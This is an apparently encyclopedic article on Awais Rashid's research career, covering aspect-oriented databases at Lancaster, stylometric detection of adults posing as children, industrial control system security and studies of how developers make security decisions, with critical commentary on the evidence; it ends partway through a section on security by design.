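# Awais Rashid's career, from software engineering at Lancaster to cyber security at Bristol

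## Object databases and aspect-oriented software at Lancaster, 1999 to 2011

Awais Rashid is a computer scientist who works on the security of large software and infrastructure systems. He has been Professor of Cyber Security at the University of Bristol since 2017. Before that he spent nearly two decades at Lancaster University, where he first worked on databases and the structure of large programs and later turned to security. His career has repeatedly involved the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds university research in Britain, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is the British government's cyber security authority and part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

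### When the classes change

Rashid's doctoral thesis at Lancaster, *A database evolution approach for object-oriented databases*, dates from January 2001. One of the tools he used in it was aspects, the programming technique that took up most of his next ten years.

An object-oriented database stores a program's objects whole, while a conventional database breaks them up into rows of tables. Every object belongs to a class, a template that defines the object's attributes and what a program can do with it. Changing a class can cause problems for objects already stored and programs already written. Suppose a class for customers has one attribute for the address, and a later version splits it into street, city and postcode. Customers already in the database still have the single address, so a new program that looks up their postcode finds nothing. Old programs look for the single address, which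 new customers don't have, and the company may not want to rewrite those programs.

There is more than one way to handle an object whose class version differs from the one a program expects. Monk and Sommerville (1993), in *Schema Evolution in OODBs Using Class Versioning*, kept every version of a class and attached update and backdate functions to its attributes. An update function converts an object to the newer version, and a backdate function converts it to the older one. With enough of these functions, the database can convert an object from any version to any other. The alternative is to use error handlers, which leave the object unchanged and supply a substitute answer when a program asks for something the object lacks.

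Each database system of the time was tied to one such strategy. In *A Flexible Approach for Instance Adaptation during Class Versioning*, Rashid, Sawyer and Pulvermueller (2000) explained that changing a system's strategy took too much work. This was because the conversion code was inside the class versions themselves.

### Aspects and weaving

Crosscutting concerns, functions of a program whose code is spread over many modules, are a long-standing problem in programming. Logging can be one example. If a bank's program has classes for accounts, loans and cards, and the bank wants a log entry whenever a balance changes, the programmer has to add a logging line to every method that changes a balance, perhaps forty methods in a dozen classes. If the bank later wants each entry to include the time of day, the programmer has to find and change all forty again.

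An aspect is a separate unit that holds all the code for one such concern. The logging aspect would have two parts, a pointcut and advice. The pointcut picks out places in the program, called join points, such as every call to a method whose name begins with "setBalance". The advice is the code to run at those places, in this case the line that writes the log entry. A tool called a weaver merges the aspect with the classes, either before the program runs or while it is running. The account classes contain no mention of logging, and a programmer who wants the time of day in the log edits only one file.

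Gregor Kiczales led the teams at Xerox PARC that developed aspect-oriented programming and AspectJ, its best-known language, which adds aspects to Java. Researchers at Lancaster began working on this style of programming around 1997. In *From Object-Oriented to Aspect-Oriented Databases*, Rashid and Pulvermueller (2000) complained that researchers had largely ignored aspects inside databases, although the code that converts old objects is highly crosscutting.

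### How SADES works

Rashid built his ideas into a prototype, the Semi-Autonomous Database Evolution System, introduced in a short workshop paper, *SADES* (1998). When a maintainer changes a class, SADES keeps the old version alongside the new one, so the database has to track how the versions are related. It holds a descriptive record, or meta-object, for each class version. The usual practice was to store the links between versions as attributes in these records.

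Rashid and Sawyer (2000), in *Object database evolution using separation of concerns*, argued that existing systems are rigid partly because they store links inside records, so anyone who wants a different kind of link must alter the records. SADES instead makes each link a separate object, called a "dynamic relationship", which a maintainer can add or remove without changing the class versions it connects. Rashid (2001) also explained this design in a conference paper with the same title as the thesis.

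SADES treats the conversion code similarly, keeping it in aspects outside the class versions. If five versions of the customer class each contained their own update and backdate functions instead, a maintainer who decided that error handlers would suit the database better would have to rewrite all five. In SADES, the maintainer swaps the aspects. Rashid and his co-authors showed this by fitting both strategies to the system in turn. Their demonstration establishes that the swap works, but it doesn't measure how much labour it would save the maintainer of a large commercial database.

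AspectJ could finish weaving before the program ran, but a conversion aspect in a database has to last as long as the data, and people will edit it after the system has woven it in. In *Weaving Aspects in a Persistent Environment*, Rashid described two solutions to this problem, one for programmers who already use an aspect language and one for database administrators. The second, which he used in SADES, was to build a weaver into the database itself.

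A built-in weaver of this kind can work on demand. Every aspect carries two timestamps, one for its last weaving and one for its last edit, and the weaver compares them whenever a program needs the aspect:

- If the aspect has never been woven, the weaver puts in the whole of it.
- If the last weaving is more recent than the last edit, there is nothing to do.
- If somebody has edited the aspect since, the weaver works out the difference between the present definition and the one it last used, removes the outdated parts and weaves in only what changed.

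In the last case, the database must also have saved the previous definition, because the weaver cannot remove old code without a record of it. Rashid compared two ways of storing aspects. Aspects kept in the database as live objects, which take control at each join point, are easy to modify but slow. Aspects stored as plain code run fast once woven, but a program can no longer inspect them.

Rashid's work with AspectJ produced a small piece of evidence on whether aspects make software easier to change. He connected AspectJ to Jasmine, a commercial object database, through a pipeline that included a step just to replace dollar signs, a character Jasmine reserved. He built this prototype on one test release of AspectJ, then had to move it to a later one that had dropped features he relied on. He made all the repairs in the aspects and left the application classes unchanged. This counts in favour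 of aspects, though Rashid was repairing his own prototype.

Rashid used aspects for only some of the concerns in SADES. For others he chose composition filters, which intercept the messages between objects, or adaptive programming, in which an operation does not depend on the exact layout of the classes. His book *Aspect-Oriented Database Systems* made the general case for aspects in databases. The publication list on Lancaster University's *Professor Awais Rashid* page dates it to October 2004, while a biographical page, *Dr. Awais Rashid, Lancaster University*, gives 2003.

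### Aspects before there is any code

By then most of his effort had moved from databases to the earlier stages of software development. The argument for the move is that crosscutting concerns appear before anyone starts to program. A sentence such as "all customer data must be secure" affects nearly every other sentence in a requirements document, and an engineer who notices this only in the code has noticed it late. In *Aspect-Oriented software development beyond programming*, Rashid, Garcia and Moreira (2006) therefore described aspect-oriented software development (AOSD) as the use of aspects throughout a system's life, from requirements and design to code.

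The Lancaster group wrote tools for this, including EA-Miner (2005), which searched requirements documents for likely crosscutting concerns. *Revealing Crosscutting Concerns in Textual Requirements Documents*, a later study of such tools on industry systems, started from the complaint that nobody still knew whether they gave accurate results on large texts.

EA-Analyzer, from 2009, then looked for conflicts between the concerns. For example, one requirement might be to encrypt every payment, and another to respond within a second. Both affect the same payment feature, and they may conflict. In a two-page workshop paper on the tool, Sardinha, Rashid and colleagues (2009) explained that engineers should see such trade-offs before they derive the architecture.

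The method was a naive Bayes classifier, the word-counting technique familiar from early junk-mail filters. Engineers first wrote composition rules that stated which requirements bear on which others. From the requirements that met under a rule, the tool collected the words, and after that it ignored grammar and meaning altogether. It then chose between two labels, "Conflict" and "Harmony", by the formula

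$$v = \arg\max_{v_j} \; P(v_j)\prod_i P(a_i \mid v_j)$$

where $v_j$ is one of the two labels and $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ are the words. $P(v_j)$ is how common the label is, and $P(a_i \mid v_j)$ how often the word turns up under that label, both learned from examples. The tool multiplies these together for each label and picks the larger product. The "naive" part is the assumption that, once the label is known, each word occurs independently of the others. That is false of any real sentence, but it keeps the sums easy.

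Sardinha, Chitchyan and colleagues (2009) tested EA-Analyzer on three industrial requirements documents from different fields. They trained it on one, tested it on the other two, and reported accuracy of up to 92.97%. In a longer journal paper, Sardinha, Chitchyan, Weston and colleagues (2013) added a fourth document, an academic case that researchers used as a benchmark, and reported accuracy of up to 93.90%. Training on one field and testing on another is a reasonable test because memorising subject vocabulary is not enough to do well. However, these figures are the best results, and accuracy can overstate a classifier's performance if conflicts are rare. If nine in ten combinations were harmonious, a program that always answered "Harmony" would score 90% without finding any conflicts.

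Rashid also applied aspects to software product lines, where a company builds a family of similar products from common parts and must manage the features that differ. Aspects suit this work because an optional feature often affects many parts at once. *Aspect-Oriented, Model-Driven, Software Product Lines* (Rashid, Royer and Rummler, 2011) is a 464-page book on the approach.

### AOSD-Europe

While the requirements work continued, Rashid, by then a senior lecturer in the Computing Department, also coordinated a much larger project, a four-year network called AOSD-Europe. In December 2004 Lancaster University (2004) announced that the European Commission had awarded the network €4.4 million, about £3.1 million. Nine of its eleven members were academic, according to the partner list on VUB's *AOSD EUROPE* page: Lancaster, Twente, Darmstadt, Trinity College Dublin, the French institute INRIA,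 Málaga, the Technion in Israel, and the Belgian universities of Leuven and Brussels (VUB). The other two were Siemens and IBM's British company.

AOSD-Europe aimed to bring together European groups that had been working separately, in four "virtual laboratories" for analysis and design, programming languages, formal methods and applications. The *AOSD-Europe* page on CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, lists the main results as a software workbench called the Atelier, training courses, and studies of whether aspects repay what a company spends on them. Rashid was also founding co-editor-in-chief of the field's journal, *Transactions on Aspect-Oriented Software Development*, and programme co-chair of its main conference in 2006.

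Rashid told the university's press office at the launch that aspects were "going to transform" the way people develop software. IBM's support gave him some reason for confidence. The field's 2004 conference had met in Lancaster that March, and Kiczales reported in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that an IBM vice president had used the opening speech to commit the company to aspects in its products. IBM was already using AspectJ in its WebSphere line. IBM's head of AspectJ development was more cautious, describing a policy of introducing aspects slowly, first to help developers and later in the shipped product.

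### Do aspects make software easier to change?

In its results sheet on CORDIS, which lists Rashid as the contact, AOSD-Europe claimed an advantage of up to 40% over traditional methods. The figure is hard to interpret because AOSD-Europe applied it to "benefits" in general, without giving a unit or explaining the comparison. The people who produced the sheet also had an interest in justifying the network.

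Several companies described their experience with aspects at an industry programme in April 2008, whose abstracts are on modularity.info. The Belgian firm Cegeka presented a social insurance system with a budget of more than 26,000 person-days, in which aspects kept transaction handling and auditing out of the business code. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, reported less maintenance effort and shorter lead times with an aspect language it had written for C. A Siemens engineer who had tried AspectJ on standard crosscutting concerns found gaps in the language even for persistence, the storing of objects, which ought to have been a showcase. Rashid gave a talk there called "Does AOSD Work?". He thought that aspect-oriented software development did improve quality in real projects, but he named two obstacles to adoption. Companies already had more new technology than they could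 absorb, and developers hesitated to deploy aspects because they lacked ways to test them separately.

Two years later Rashid, Cottenier and colleagues (2010) published the network's survey of industrial projects in *Aspect-oriented software development in practice*. The systems were medium to large, in fields including telecommunications, e-health, transport and multimedia. They credited aspects with better working practices and a better return on investment, but also warned of pitfalls. Companies mostly applied aspects to well-known crosscutting problems and introduced them step by step, starting with developers' own needs and features outside the core product, much as IBM had in 2004. Because every system in the survey used aspects, it had no comparable projects without them and would have missed firms that had tried the technique and dropped it.

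The main technical objection is that a pointcut can stop working when someone changes the code it refers to. In the bank's program, if a colleague who doesn't know about the logging aspect renames "setBalance" to "updateBalance", the program still compiles and runs, but the pointcut no longer matches anything and the log entries stop without an error message. Programmers call this the fragile pointcut problem. Kiczales mentioned it in his 2004 report and expected better tools to solve it. The Lancaster group also worked on it, and in 2008 and 2009 Rashid co-wrote papers on a tool to repair pointcuts after such changes.

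A developer writing an aspect makes assumptions about which other aspects will be present, how the underlying code behaves and what is true at the join points. Researchers had agreed for some time that developers should write such assumptions down, but nobody had studied what they were. In *Aspect assumptions*, Zschaler and Rashid (2011) identified assumptions in three medium-sized open-source AspectJ projects and sorted them into a first classification. Three projects are too few to show how common each type is, but the study makes it hard to argue that an aspect is independent of the code it is woven into.

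Aspects make it easier to change the crosscutting concern itself, and Rashid's AspectJ port and the ASML report both support that. But they also add a risk when somebody changes the underlying classes, which happens constantly in most systems. At the end of this period, it was still unclear whether the benefits outweighed this risk. *Evidence-Based Comparison of Modularity Support Between Java and Object Teams* (2011) warned of a "lack of quantitative evidence" for the benefits, more than a decade after the technique appeared.

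Aspect-oriented programming was adopted in practice, but for a narrow range of uses. The AspectJ weaver was downloaded 13,021 times in January 2007, according to *How AspectJ is Used*, although few substantial programs written with it had appeared in the open literature. Widely used Java frameworks such as Spring and JBoss also use aspects for jobs like transactions and security. In February 2013 a programmer on the AspectJ mailing list asked about large-scale uses beyond logging and security, and Rashid (2013), in *Are there Large-scale AOP use cases?*, referred him to the 2010 survey. *Decoupling Adaptive Control in TeaStore* (2025) describes AspectJ as still the most popular aspect extension for Java, but lists fragile pointcuts and difficult debugging as its limitations.

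## The turn to security and the founding of Security Lancaster, 2008 to 2017

Rashid began his first large security project, Isis, in 2008, while he was still working on aspects. It aimed to help the police find adults who posed as children in online chat and people who shared images of child sexual abuse. Lancaster University lists Rashid as the project's leader and the sociologist Corinne May-Chahal as one of his co-investigators, and dates the project from June 2008 to October 2011. EPSRC and the Economic and Social Research Council funded it, according to The Engineer's *Language analysis tool to ascertain age and gender*. Researchers at Middlesex and Swansea universities also took part. They worked with the Child Exploitation and Online Protection Centre (CEOP), the British police body for such crimes.

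### Code words on file-sharing networks

A file-sharing network such as Gnutella has no central computer. Each user's machine passes on other people's searches, so a researcher who joins with modified software can record a large part of the traffic. Lancaster researchers did this for a month in early 2005, and two CEOP specialists then read 10,000 of the searches. *Forensics Software for Detecting Online Paedophile Activity*, by Walkerdine, Greenwood and colleagues, puts the share related to illegal sexual content at 1.6% of searches and 2.4% of responses.

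People who look for this material use code words, and the words change. Scientific American's *Pedophile-Proof Chat Rooms?* reported that 53% of the search terms in the Gnutella study contained code words CEOP had not yet recorded. The Lancaster team then gave volunteers ten popular search words and asked which referred to child abuse. The volunteers were right less than half the time when they saw each word alone, and 94% of the time when they saw the whole search it came from. Rashid wanted software to infer an unknown word's meaning in the same way, from the words that regularly appear beside it, so that the police would have a dictionary that updated automatically.

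### How writing shows age

The other half of Isis relied on stylometry, the measurement of writing style. Teenagers and adults differ in vocabulary, spelling, grammar and punctuation, often out of habits they don't notice. A program can count these features in a large collection of text from each age group, then check which group a new piece of writing resembles more. Walkerdine and colleagues could build on existing techniques that separated men from women, people over 35 from those under 35, and speakers from different parts of Britain.

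In her doctoral thesis, *Detecting Deceptive Behaviour in the Wild*, which Rashid supervised until he left Lancaster, Peersman (2018) worked out which features are useful in very short messages, using posts from Netlog, a social network popular in Flanders. She got her best results by combining four-character sequences with habits typical of young people online, such as emoticons, repeated letters and strings of capitals. The sequences cope well with bad spelling because a misspelt word still shares some of them with the correct one. Her program told under-16s from over-20s with 84.1% accuracy, using a single message of about 13 words and symbols from each person and equal numbers from each age group.

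### The school test of 2010

In June 2010 Lancaster announced the results of an experiment at Queen Elizabeth School in Kirkby Lonsdale, Cumbria. Groups of pupils, 350 in all, had been chatting online for several months to give the researchers samples of informal writing. The pupils didn't know that the researchers were also testing whether they could recognise an adult posing as a child. Lancaster University's *Child Protection in a Digital World* describes the sessions as similar to a Turing test: half of the hidden chat partners were children, and half were adults pretending to be children.

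Only 18% of the pupils guessed correctly, according to the university's press release, *Software developers tackle child grooming on the net* (2010). Girls did better than boys (22% against 16%), and even 17-year-olds struggled. Rashid explained that the pupils relied on the subject of the conversation, on slang, and on whether the other person claimed to be a child, all of which an adult can fake. The software correctly identified whether a child or an adult had written a chat in 47 of 50 cases.

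That is 94%, but with only 50 cases the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 84% to 98%. The university did not explain how the researchers had chosen the chats, how long they were, or whether the three errors were adults mistaken for children or the reverse. The comparison with the pupils is also uneven, because the 18% appears to describe pupils who were talking to an adult, whereas the software had to classify writing by both adults and children. A pupil who believed everyone was a child would have been wrong about every adult but right about every child. The result is also dated, because the slang and chat rooms of 2010 have gone.

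Peersman later ran a smaller test with a clearer design. She paired 24 adults, including teachers and police officers, with 24 children aged 12 to 14 for a 20-minute chat. The adults pretended to be between 12 and 15 and tried to get personal details. Every child believed their partner was under 16, and three agreed to meet at a shopping centre.

Peersman then compared two programs for analysing the chats. The first judged all of a person's messages together and missed 10 of the 24 adults. The second estimated the writer's age from each message separately, then combined the estimates, and caught all 24. She explained that an adult can imitate a teenager for most of a conversation but slips now and then, and a few slips are easily missed in a large block of text. However, the second program also labelled 9 of the 24 real children as adults.

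### The objection to monitoring

Critics had warned of mistakes of this kind soon after Isis began. Anthony Finkelstein, a computer scientist at University College London, told Scientific American in 2008 that automated monitoring would produce many false alarms, which would take police time away from other work.

A rough calculation supports him. If one chat in a thousand involved an adult posing as a child, and the software were right 94% of the time about adults and children alike, then in 100,000 chats it would catch 94 of the 100 adults but also flag about 6,000 children. Finkelstein preferred traditional intelligence work and better-funded social programmes for teenagers. Scientific American also cited an estimate that only 5% of online crimes against children involved deception, which would limit what a tool for detecting false ages could achieve.

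John Morris of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, was more worried about privacy. He did not object to social networks helping the police if they chose to and told their customers. But he thought that monitoring required by governments would threaten the privacy of law-abiding people and burden sites that had nothing to do with the crime. The same dispute arose again over the scanning of private messages, which Rashid's later national centre, REPHRAIN, assessed.

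The project responded by building what Walkerdine and colleagues called an "ethics-centred" monitoring framework. They treated the risk of wrongly identifying an innocent person and the protection of users' privacy as research problems alongside the technical ones. They wrote that their goal was to support investigators who had too much text to read, "not automation". The Swansea team consulted the police and other interested groups about the tools and worked on ethical methods, according to the grant record in UKRI's *ISIS*.

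This answers only part of the criticism. If an investigator checks each alarm, a child is less likely to suffer from a mistake, but this checking is the burden Finkelstein described. Consultation could improve the design of the tools, but the researchers could not control whether a government later made monitoring compulsory.

### What became of the tools

The chat software became part of a toolkit for detectives. *Who am I?* (Rashid, Baron and colleagues, 2013) presented it as a way to find clues to the person or group behind one or more online identities. Police in Kent, Lancashire and Merseyside tried it between 2010 and 2012, and London's Metropolitan Police in 2013. The officers agreed that it worked accurately on real data and saved a great deal of reading, but this comes from Lancaster's own account of its research benefits, written for a national assessment of universities.

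The university also set up a company, Isis Forensics, to sell the technology. It attracted £400,000 of venture capital, employed the equivalent of four full-time staff and licensed the toolkit to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. A phone app called Child Defence, which let children check the likely age of the person messaging them, had just over 1,000 downloads.

The company soon looked beyond child protection. The Next Web's *Think it's easy to hide your true identity online?* (2012) suggested that businesses could use its technology to combat fraud or to target advertising by how old people sounded. The journalist declared a business connection with one of the company's executives. Profiling customers this way is quite different from the purpose that had justified the research, and it makes Morris's concern about privacy easier to understand.

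Rashid continued to work on file-sharing in iCOP, a European project he led from 2011 to 2013. Existing police tools compared files with a database of known child abuse images, so they could not recognise new ones. A new image may mean that a child is being abused now. Downloading every candidate file was impractical, so the iCOP software first estimated from the wording of a file's name how likely the file was to contain abuse, which reduced the number of files to download.

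### Security Lancaster

In October 2012 Baroness Neville-Jones, a former British security minister, opened Security Lancaster, a research centre that brought this work together with other security research at the university. Rashid and the psychologist Paul Taylor were its joint directors. Lancaster University's *Opening of security centre* (2012) listed its subjects as cyber security, social unrest and new technologies, interviews with vulnerable witnesses, and radicalisation. The range reflected the two directors' backgrounds, and Isis had already combined computing with social science in a similar way. The centre worked with the police, the security services and companies such as BT and Cisco. Taylor later directed the Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats, a national centre based at Lancaster and funded by Britain's security and intelligence agencies. Rashid was a co-investigator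 on some of its projects.

Earlier in 2012 Lancaster had become one of the first eight Academic Centres of Excellence in Cyber Security Research, a status that GCHQ and EPSRC give to universities with established research in the field. *Academic excellence rewarded* (Martin, 2012) lists the others as Bristol, Imperial College London, Oxford, Queen's University Belfast, Royal Holloway, Southampton and University College London. Each of the eight received £50,000, and the status lasted five years. The money would not have paid for one researcher over that time, so the main benefits were probably recognition and closer contact with GCHQ. The government hoped the scheme would attract good academics and students and encourage other universities to develop the subject.

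Rashid held the grant for Lancaster's centre. In April 2017 Lancaster University (2017) announced that the NCSC and EPSRC had renewed the centre's status, which had become less exclusive now that there were 14 centres. Rashid spoke for Security Lancaster as its director, shortly before he moved to Bristol.

### Industrial systems and "unknown knowns"

In these years Rashid also worked on industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment in power stations and water plants. Defenders usually monitor a plant's network traffic without adding to it, which takes few resources but can miss up to about half of attacks in laboratory tests. Querying the controllers directly detects more attacks, but it can overload old equipment.

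William Jardine, then a student at Lancaster, worked with Rashid and others on SENAMI, a system for detecting attacks on industrial controllers. It learns normal traffic patterns, checks for departures from them every 30 seconds, and reads only a few revealing values from the controller. According to Security Lancaster's *News Archive* (2017), it detected almost all the simpler attacks in the university's laboratory and many of the harder ones. The tests covered only one family of Siemens equipment.

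Another project applied the requirements engineering of Rashid's earlier career to security. Organisations often take their security requirements from standard checklists, but attackers change their methods faster than the checklists change. In *Discovering "Unknown Known" Security Requirements*, Rashid, Naqvi and colleagues looked for precautions that past break-ins had shown to be necessary but the checklists lacked. They called these "unknown knowns".

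For each of 11 data thefts, they drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces an incident back through its causes, and marked where a precaution could have stopped the theft. They then compared the incidents and sorted the causes and remedies into categories until, at about the ninth incident, further cases added almost nothing.

They compared their results with a widely used list of 20 security controls and found nine requirements that it lacked and four that it covered only in part. One missing requirement was to erase or encrypt sensitive data in a computer's memory before malicious software could copy it. They sent their findings to the list's publisher, and the next version included several of their recommendations. The publisher did not record where its changes came from, so the findings' influence is likely but not certain.

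### The security decisions game

Even with a good checklist, an organisation must decide what to pay for first. Rashid and his colleagues designed a tabletop game, Decisions and Disruptions, to study how people make that choice. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Frey, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) reported on 12 sessions with 43 players.

The players run security for a small utility company, represented by a Lego board. At the plant, computers control water turbines, and an internet connection links the plant to the company's offices. The game has four rounds, each standing for two months. In each round a team receives $100,000, plus anything it has saved, and agrees on which defences to buy. Most cost $30,000, including firewalls, antivirus software and staff training. Surveillance cameras and network monitoring each cost $50,000 per site, while encryption and a threat assessment, which describes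 the likely attackers, cost $20,000 each. A team must pay for an audit of the company's equipment before it can buy encryption or software updates.

The game master then announces which attacks succeeded. Amateur hackers use simple methods from the first round. Organised criminals work in stages. For instance, they trick an employee into giving up a password in round one, take control of a server in round two and steal data in rounds three and four. Staff training in round one would stop the first step. Foreign states also attack, but the researchers didn't expect any team to stop these attacks and left them out of the score. A team earned one point for each of the other 33 attacks it blocked. Every team faced the same attacks in the same order, so the researchers could compare the teams' results.

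Each team consisted entirely of security experts, computer scientists without security training, or managers trained in neither field. There were four teams of each kind, two from universities and two from industry. To measure priorities, the researchers gave a purchase four points if a team made it in round one, three in round two, and so on, down to zero if the team never made it.

| | Security experts | Computer scientists | Managers |
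|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| Teams that bought a threat assessment in round one | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Average priority of staff training (maximum 4) | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| Attacks blocked, lowest to highest team (of 33) | 22 to 29 | 27 to 31 | 27 to 29 |

The training averages here come from the study's list of purchases because its text gives an average of 7.5 for the computer scientists, which is above the maximum of four.

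The security experts bought expensive network monitoring early. Its average score among them was 4 out of a possible 8, against 1.75 among the computer scientists. Security experts also made up the two lowest-scoring teams. The worst team, four doctoral students, encrypted the company's data in the first round but left the offices without a firewall, and simple attacks got through. One of them had said, "We are security experts, we don't need a threat assessment." The next worst, four consultants, bought the assessment but decided that the company's data had little value. They kept postponing encryption after a first theft and bought it only in the last round, after two larger thefts.

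The best team was four IT engineers, the only players to buy staff training in round one. They spread their money between people and technology, kept doubting their decisions and were surprised by how well they did. The managers argued mostly from intuition, with remarks such as "I like the antivirus", but none of their teams did badly.

The sample is too small to establish that expertise makes people overconfident. The differences in total score between the three backgrounds were not statistically significant. Frey and colleagues ran 21 comparisons, and two had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05: the experts showed more interest in network monitoring than the computer scientists did, and the computer scientists showed more interest in training than the managers did. About one in 20 such comparisons will fall below that threshold by chance. Frey and colleagues wrote that both results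 remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are many tests. But with 21 tests that threshold is about 0.002, and the two p-values were 0.029 and 0.033.

Seven of the 16 "security experts" were students, including everyone on the worst team, so the comparison is weaker evidence about experienced professionals than the label implies. The score also depended on which attacks the designers thought a small utility should expect. They based the attacks on published threat reports, and the expert players accepted them as realistic, but the experts' choices might have scored better against a different set.

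The recordings are stronger evidence of how teams argued. They show players dismissing information they had paid for, and one experienced player persuading teammates to encrypt a database just in time to prevent two serious thefts. Frey and colleagues presented the work as a qualitative study, and it is most convincing as one. They released the rules for anyone to use, and *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (2021) used the same game to study further how different groups make security decisions.

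## Research at Bristol since 2017

Rashid moved from Lancaster to Bristol around the end of 2017. A conference still listed him at Lancaster that August, when Green, Lee and colleagues presented *Pains, Gains and PLCs*, a paper he had co-written on laboratory copies of industrial systems. The *Annual Report 2017* (2017) of RISCS, a British research institute for the science of cyber security, describes him as "moving to Bristol in 2018". The Bristol entry for his later paper *Catch Me If You Can* lists a grant he held there from 1 January 2018, and his University of Bristol profile lists him as chairing a workshop on 5 February. These dates are consistent with Bristol appointing him in 2017 and him starting around the new year.

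He leads the Bristol Cyber Security Group. The University of Bristol's *Bristol Cyber Security Group* page lists its three strands as cyber-physical infrastructures (such as industrial control systems), software security, and human behaviour. The group includes sociologists, psychologists and criminologists as well as computer scientists, according to *Awais Rashid* (2023), a page from REPHRAIN, the national centre he directs. The strands overlap a good deal. Much of the software research is about how programmers think, and the security decisions game from his Lancaster years was about people in charge of an industrial plant.

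### Why Johnny doesn't write secure software

Rashid brought one project with him from Lancaster, "Why Johnny doesn't write secure software", which had begun there in April 2017. The Open University's *New grant to study security and human behaviour in software development* reports that EPSRC funded it with £1,008,352. "Johnny" stands for anyone, trained or not, who writes software that other people use. Rashid told a RISCS meeting in June 2017 that programmers used to take a degree and then join a software company, but that phone apps and cheap computers like the Raspberry Pi had opened the work to almost anyone.

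The project set out to learn which security mistakes such people make, why they make them and what would help. Rashid expected that some wouldn't care about security, and that others would care but fail because their tools made it too hard. Earlier interviews by Rashid, Charles Weir and James Noble suggested another cause. RISCS reported that experienced people in the industry engaged with security when others, such as a professional tester, a product manager or another team, challenged their work. A developer working alone has few people to do this.

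In *Schrödinger's Security* (2020), van der Linden, Anthonysamy and colleagues, including Rashid, gave six app development tasks to 44 developers who had each published at least one app. Most were men under 35, 80% called themselves self-taught, and 39% worked alone. The researchers didn't tell them that the study was about security. After each task, the developers explained their choice in their own words, and two researchers independently judged whether the explanation was about security. The last column below counts everyone who gave a security reason, including people who then made a different choice.

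| Task | What counted as the secure choice | Made it | Gave a security reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up to three of eight programming aids | Include the one that checks code for security faults | 50% | 14% |
| Fix one of three faults in some code | Fix the passwords stored as plain text | 48% | 43% |
| Get help with a confusing encryption library | Official documentation early, copying from a forum late | 23% | 2% |
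| Find testers | A user group early, publishing untested late | 14% | 7% |
| Choose advertising software | Check its permissions early, adding as much as possible late | 52% | 22% |
| Write the licence | Give low priority to a ban on reverse engineering | 52% | 2% |

The licence task needs some explanation. Bans on taking software apart deter honest researchers from looking for faults, while criminals ignore them.

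Developers often made the secure choice, but outside the coding task they rarely made it for security reasons. One explained their ranking of sources of help as "Least to most effort, I'm very lazy you see". Another thought the licence didn't matter because the app was free. Van der Linden and colleagues worried that nobody can tell whether developers who choose securely for other reasons will do so again.

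Developers' choices outside of writing code can do serious damage. Some developers with slow internet connections obtained Apple's programming tools from unofficial sources, and the copies contained malicious software called XcodeGhost, which affected more than 500 million users.

The figures for secure choices deserve less weight than the figures for reasons. The statistical tests appear to treat 50% as the result of chance, but some tasks were harder to pass than others. For help, testers and advertising, a developer had to put one option in the top two of five and another in the bottom two. Random sorting would achieve this 20% of the time (2/5 × 2/4). Van der Linden and colleagues suggested that developers are especially careless when they deal with other people, but the 23% for help and 14% for testers don't show this because they are close to the rate expected by chance.

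The wording of the tasks probably also influenced the reasons. The code contained an obvious security fault, while little in the licence task suggested security. But real licences don't suggest it either, so the contrast may be realistic.

The researchers then emailed a short survey to 53,639 Android developers and received 274 usable answers, about one for every 200 invitations. Of the respondents, 67% strongly agreed that the code they wrote affected their app's security, and 59% said the same of third-party components. They were divided about whether testers and sources of help affected security, and tended to think the licence made no difference. There were too few replies to establish what developers in general believe, but the results are consistent with those from the tasks.

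Rauf, Van Der Linden and colleagues later looked more closely at developers' reasoning in *Security but not for security's sake*. They found that care for users, fear of users and social norms could all lead developers to give security more or less priority without intending to.

### Plants that have to keep running

A mistake in a waterworks' software usually takes longer to fix than one in an app, which the developer can often correct the same day. The waterworks' software runs on a programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps and valves. Installing a new version may mean stopping the controller and the water supply, so the operator has to wait for a planned shutdown, then check that the new version still reacts in time and hasn't interfered with a safety function.

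Fixes can also take a long time to reach the operator. Agarwal's *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery* (2026) describes two cases in which programmers began fixing a reported fault within a day, but the official advisories followed seven and 11 weeks later.

Researchers cannot try out attacks and defences on a live plant, where a failure could be catastrophic. *Oops I Did it Again* (Gardiner, Craggs and colleagues, 2019) describes the testbed that Rashid's group built at Bristol to use instead, drawing on lessons from a smaller one at Lancaster. It includes a water treatment rig that the German company Gunt makes for training. A pump sends dirty water through filtration, absorption and ion exchange, while sensors measure flow, temperature and pressure. The group replaced the rig's original controller with two from Siemens and added a remote unit from Schneider, because real plants mix equipment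 from several makers.

The testbed also has a tabletop model factory that picks, processes, sorts and stores objects. A building management system for heating, cooling and lighting combines a current controller model with an older one, and has a gateway for household devices such as smart lights. Researchers can swap the water plant's controllers, which sit on removable plates, and record traffic anywhere on the industrial and office networks. The testbed has no direct link to the university's network, which stops test attacks from spreading beyond it.

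University of Bristol's *Facilities* page lists later additions, including a cyber range, which simulates larger networks, and a farm testbed with a milking parlour.

In a conference talk, *Everything is Awesome or is It?*, Rashid (2019) described a staged attack on the testbed. It began at a cloud-connected data analysis platform, the kind of product that companies add to a plant so that staff can monitor its performance remotely. The attack passed through a chain of systems that trusted one another until it reached the controllers. The attackers could then push a pump beyond its safe limits while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong.

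The researchers assumed that the first break-in had succeeded because the platform relied on a component with known vulnerabilities, and a later step needed an engineer's unwitting help. The attack therefore shows that such a route can exist in a realistic network, but not how often a real attacker would succeed. Fixing the controllers alone would probably not have closed the route, because the problem was what each system accepted from the systems connected to it.

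### The argument of 2025

Rashid, Belguith and colleagues (2025) later argued that every large infrastructure contains compromised parts of this kind. They wrote the short paper, *Security-by-design Securing a compromised system*, for a symposium in memory of the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson. "Security-by-design" is crossed out in the title.

Security by design means considering security as early as possible when developing a system. *Can I Check What I Designed?* (2026) uses the example of hospital software. While the system is still a diagram, an expert asks whether an outsider could pose as a doctor, and then chooses a safeguard.

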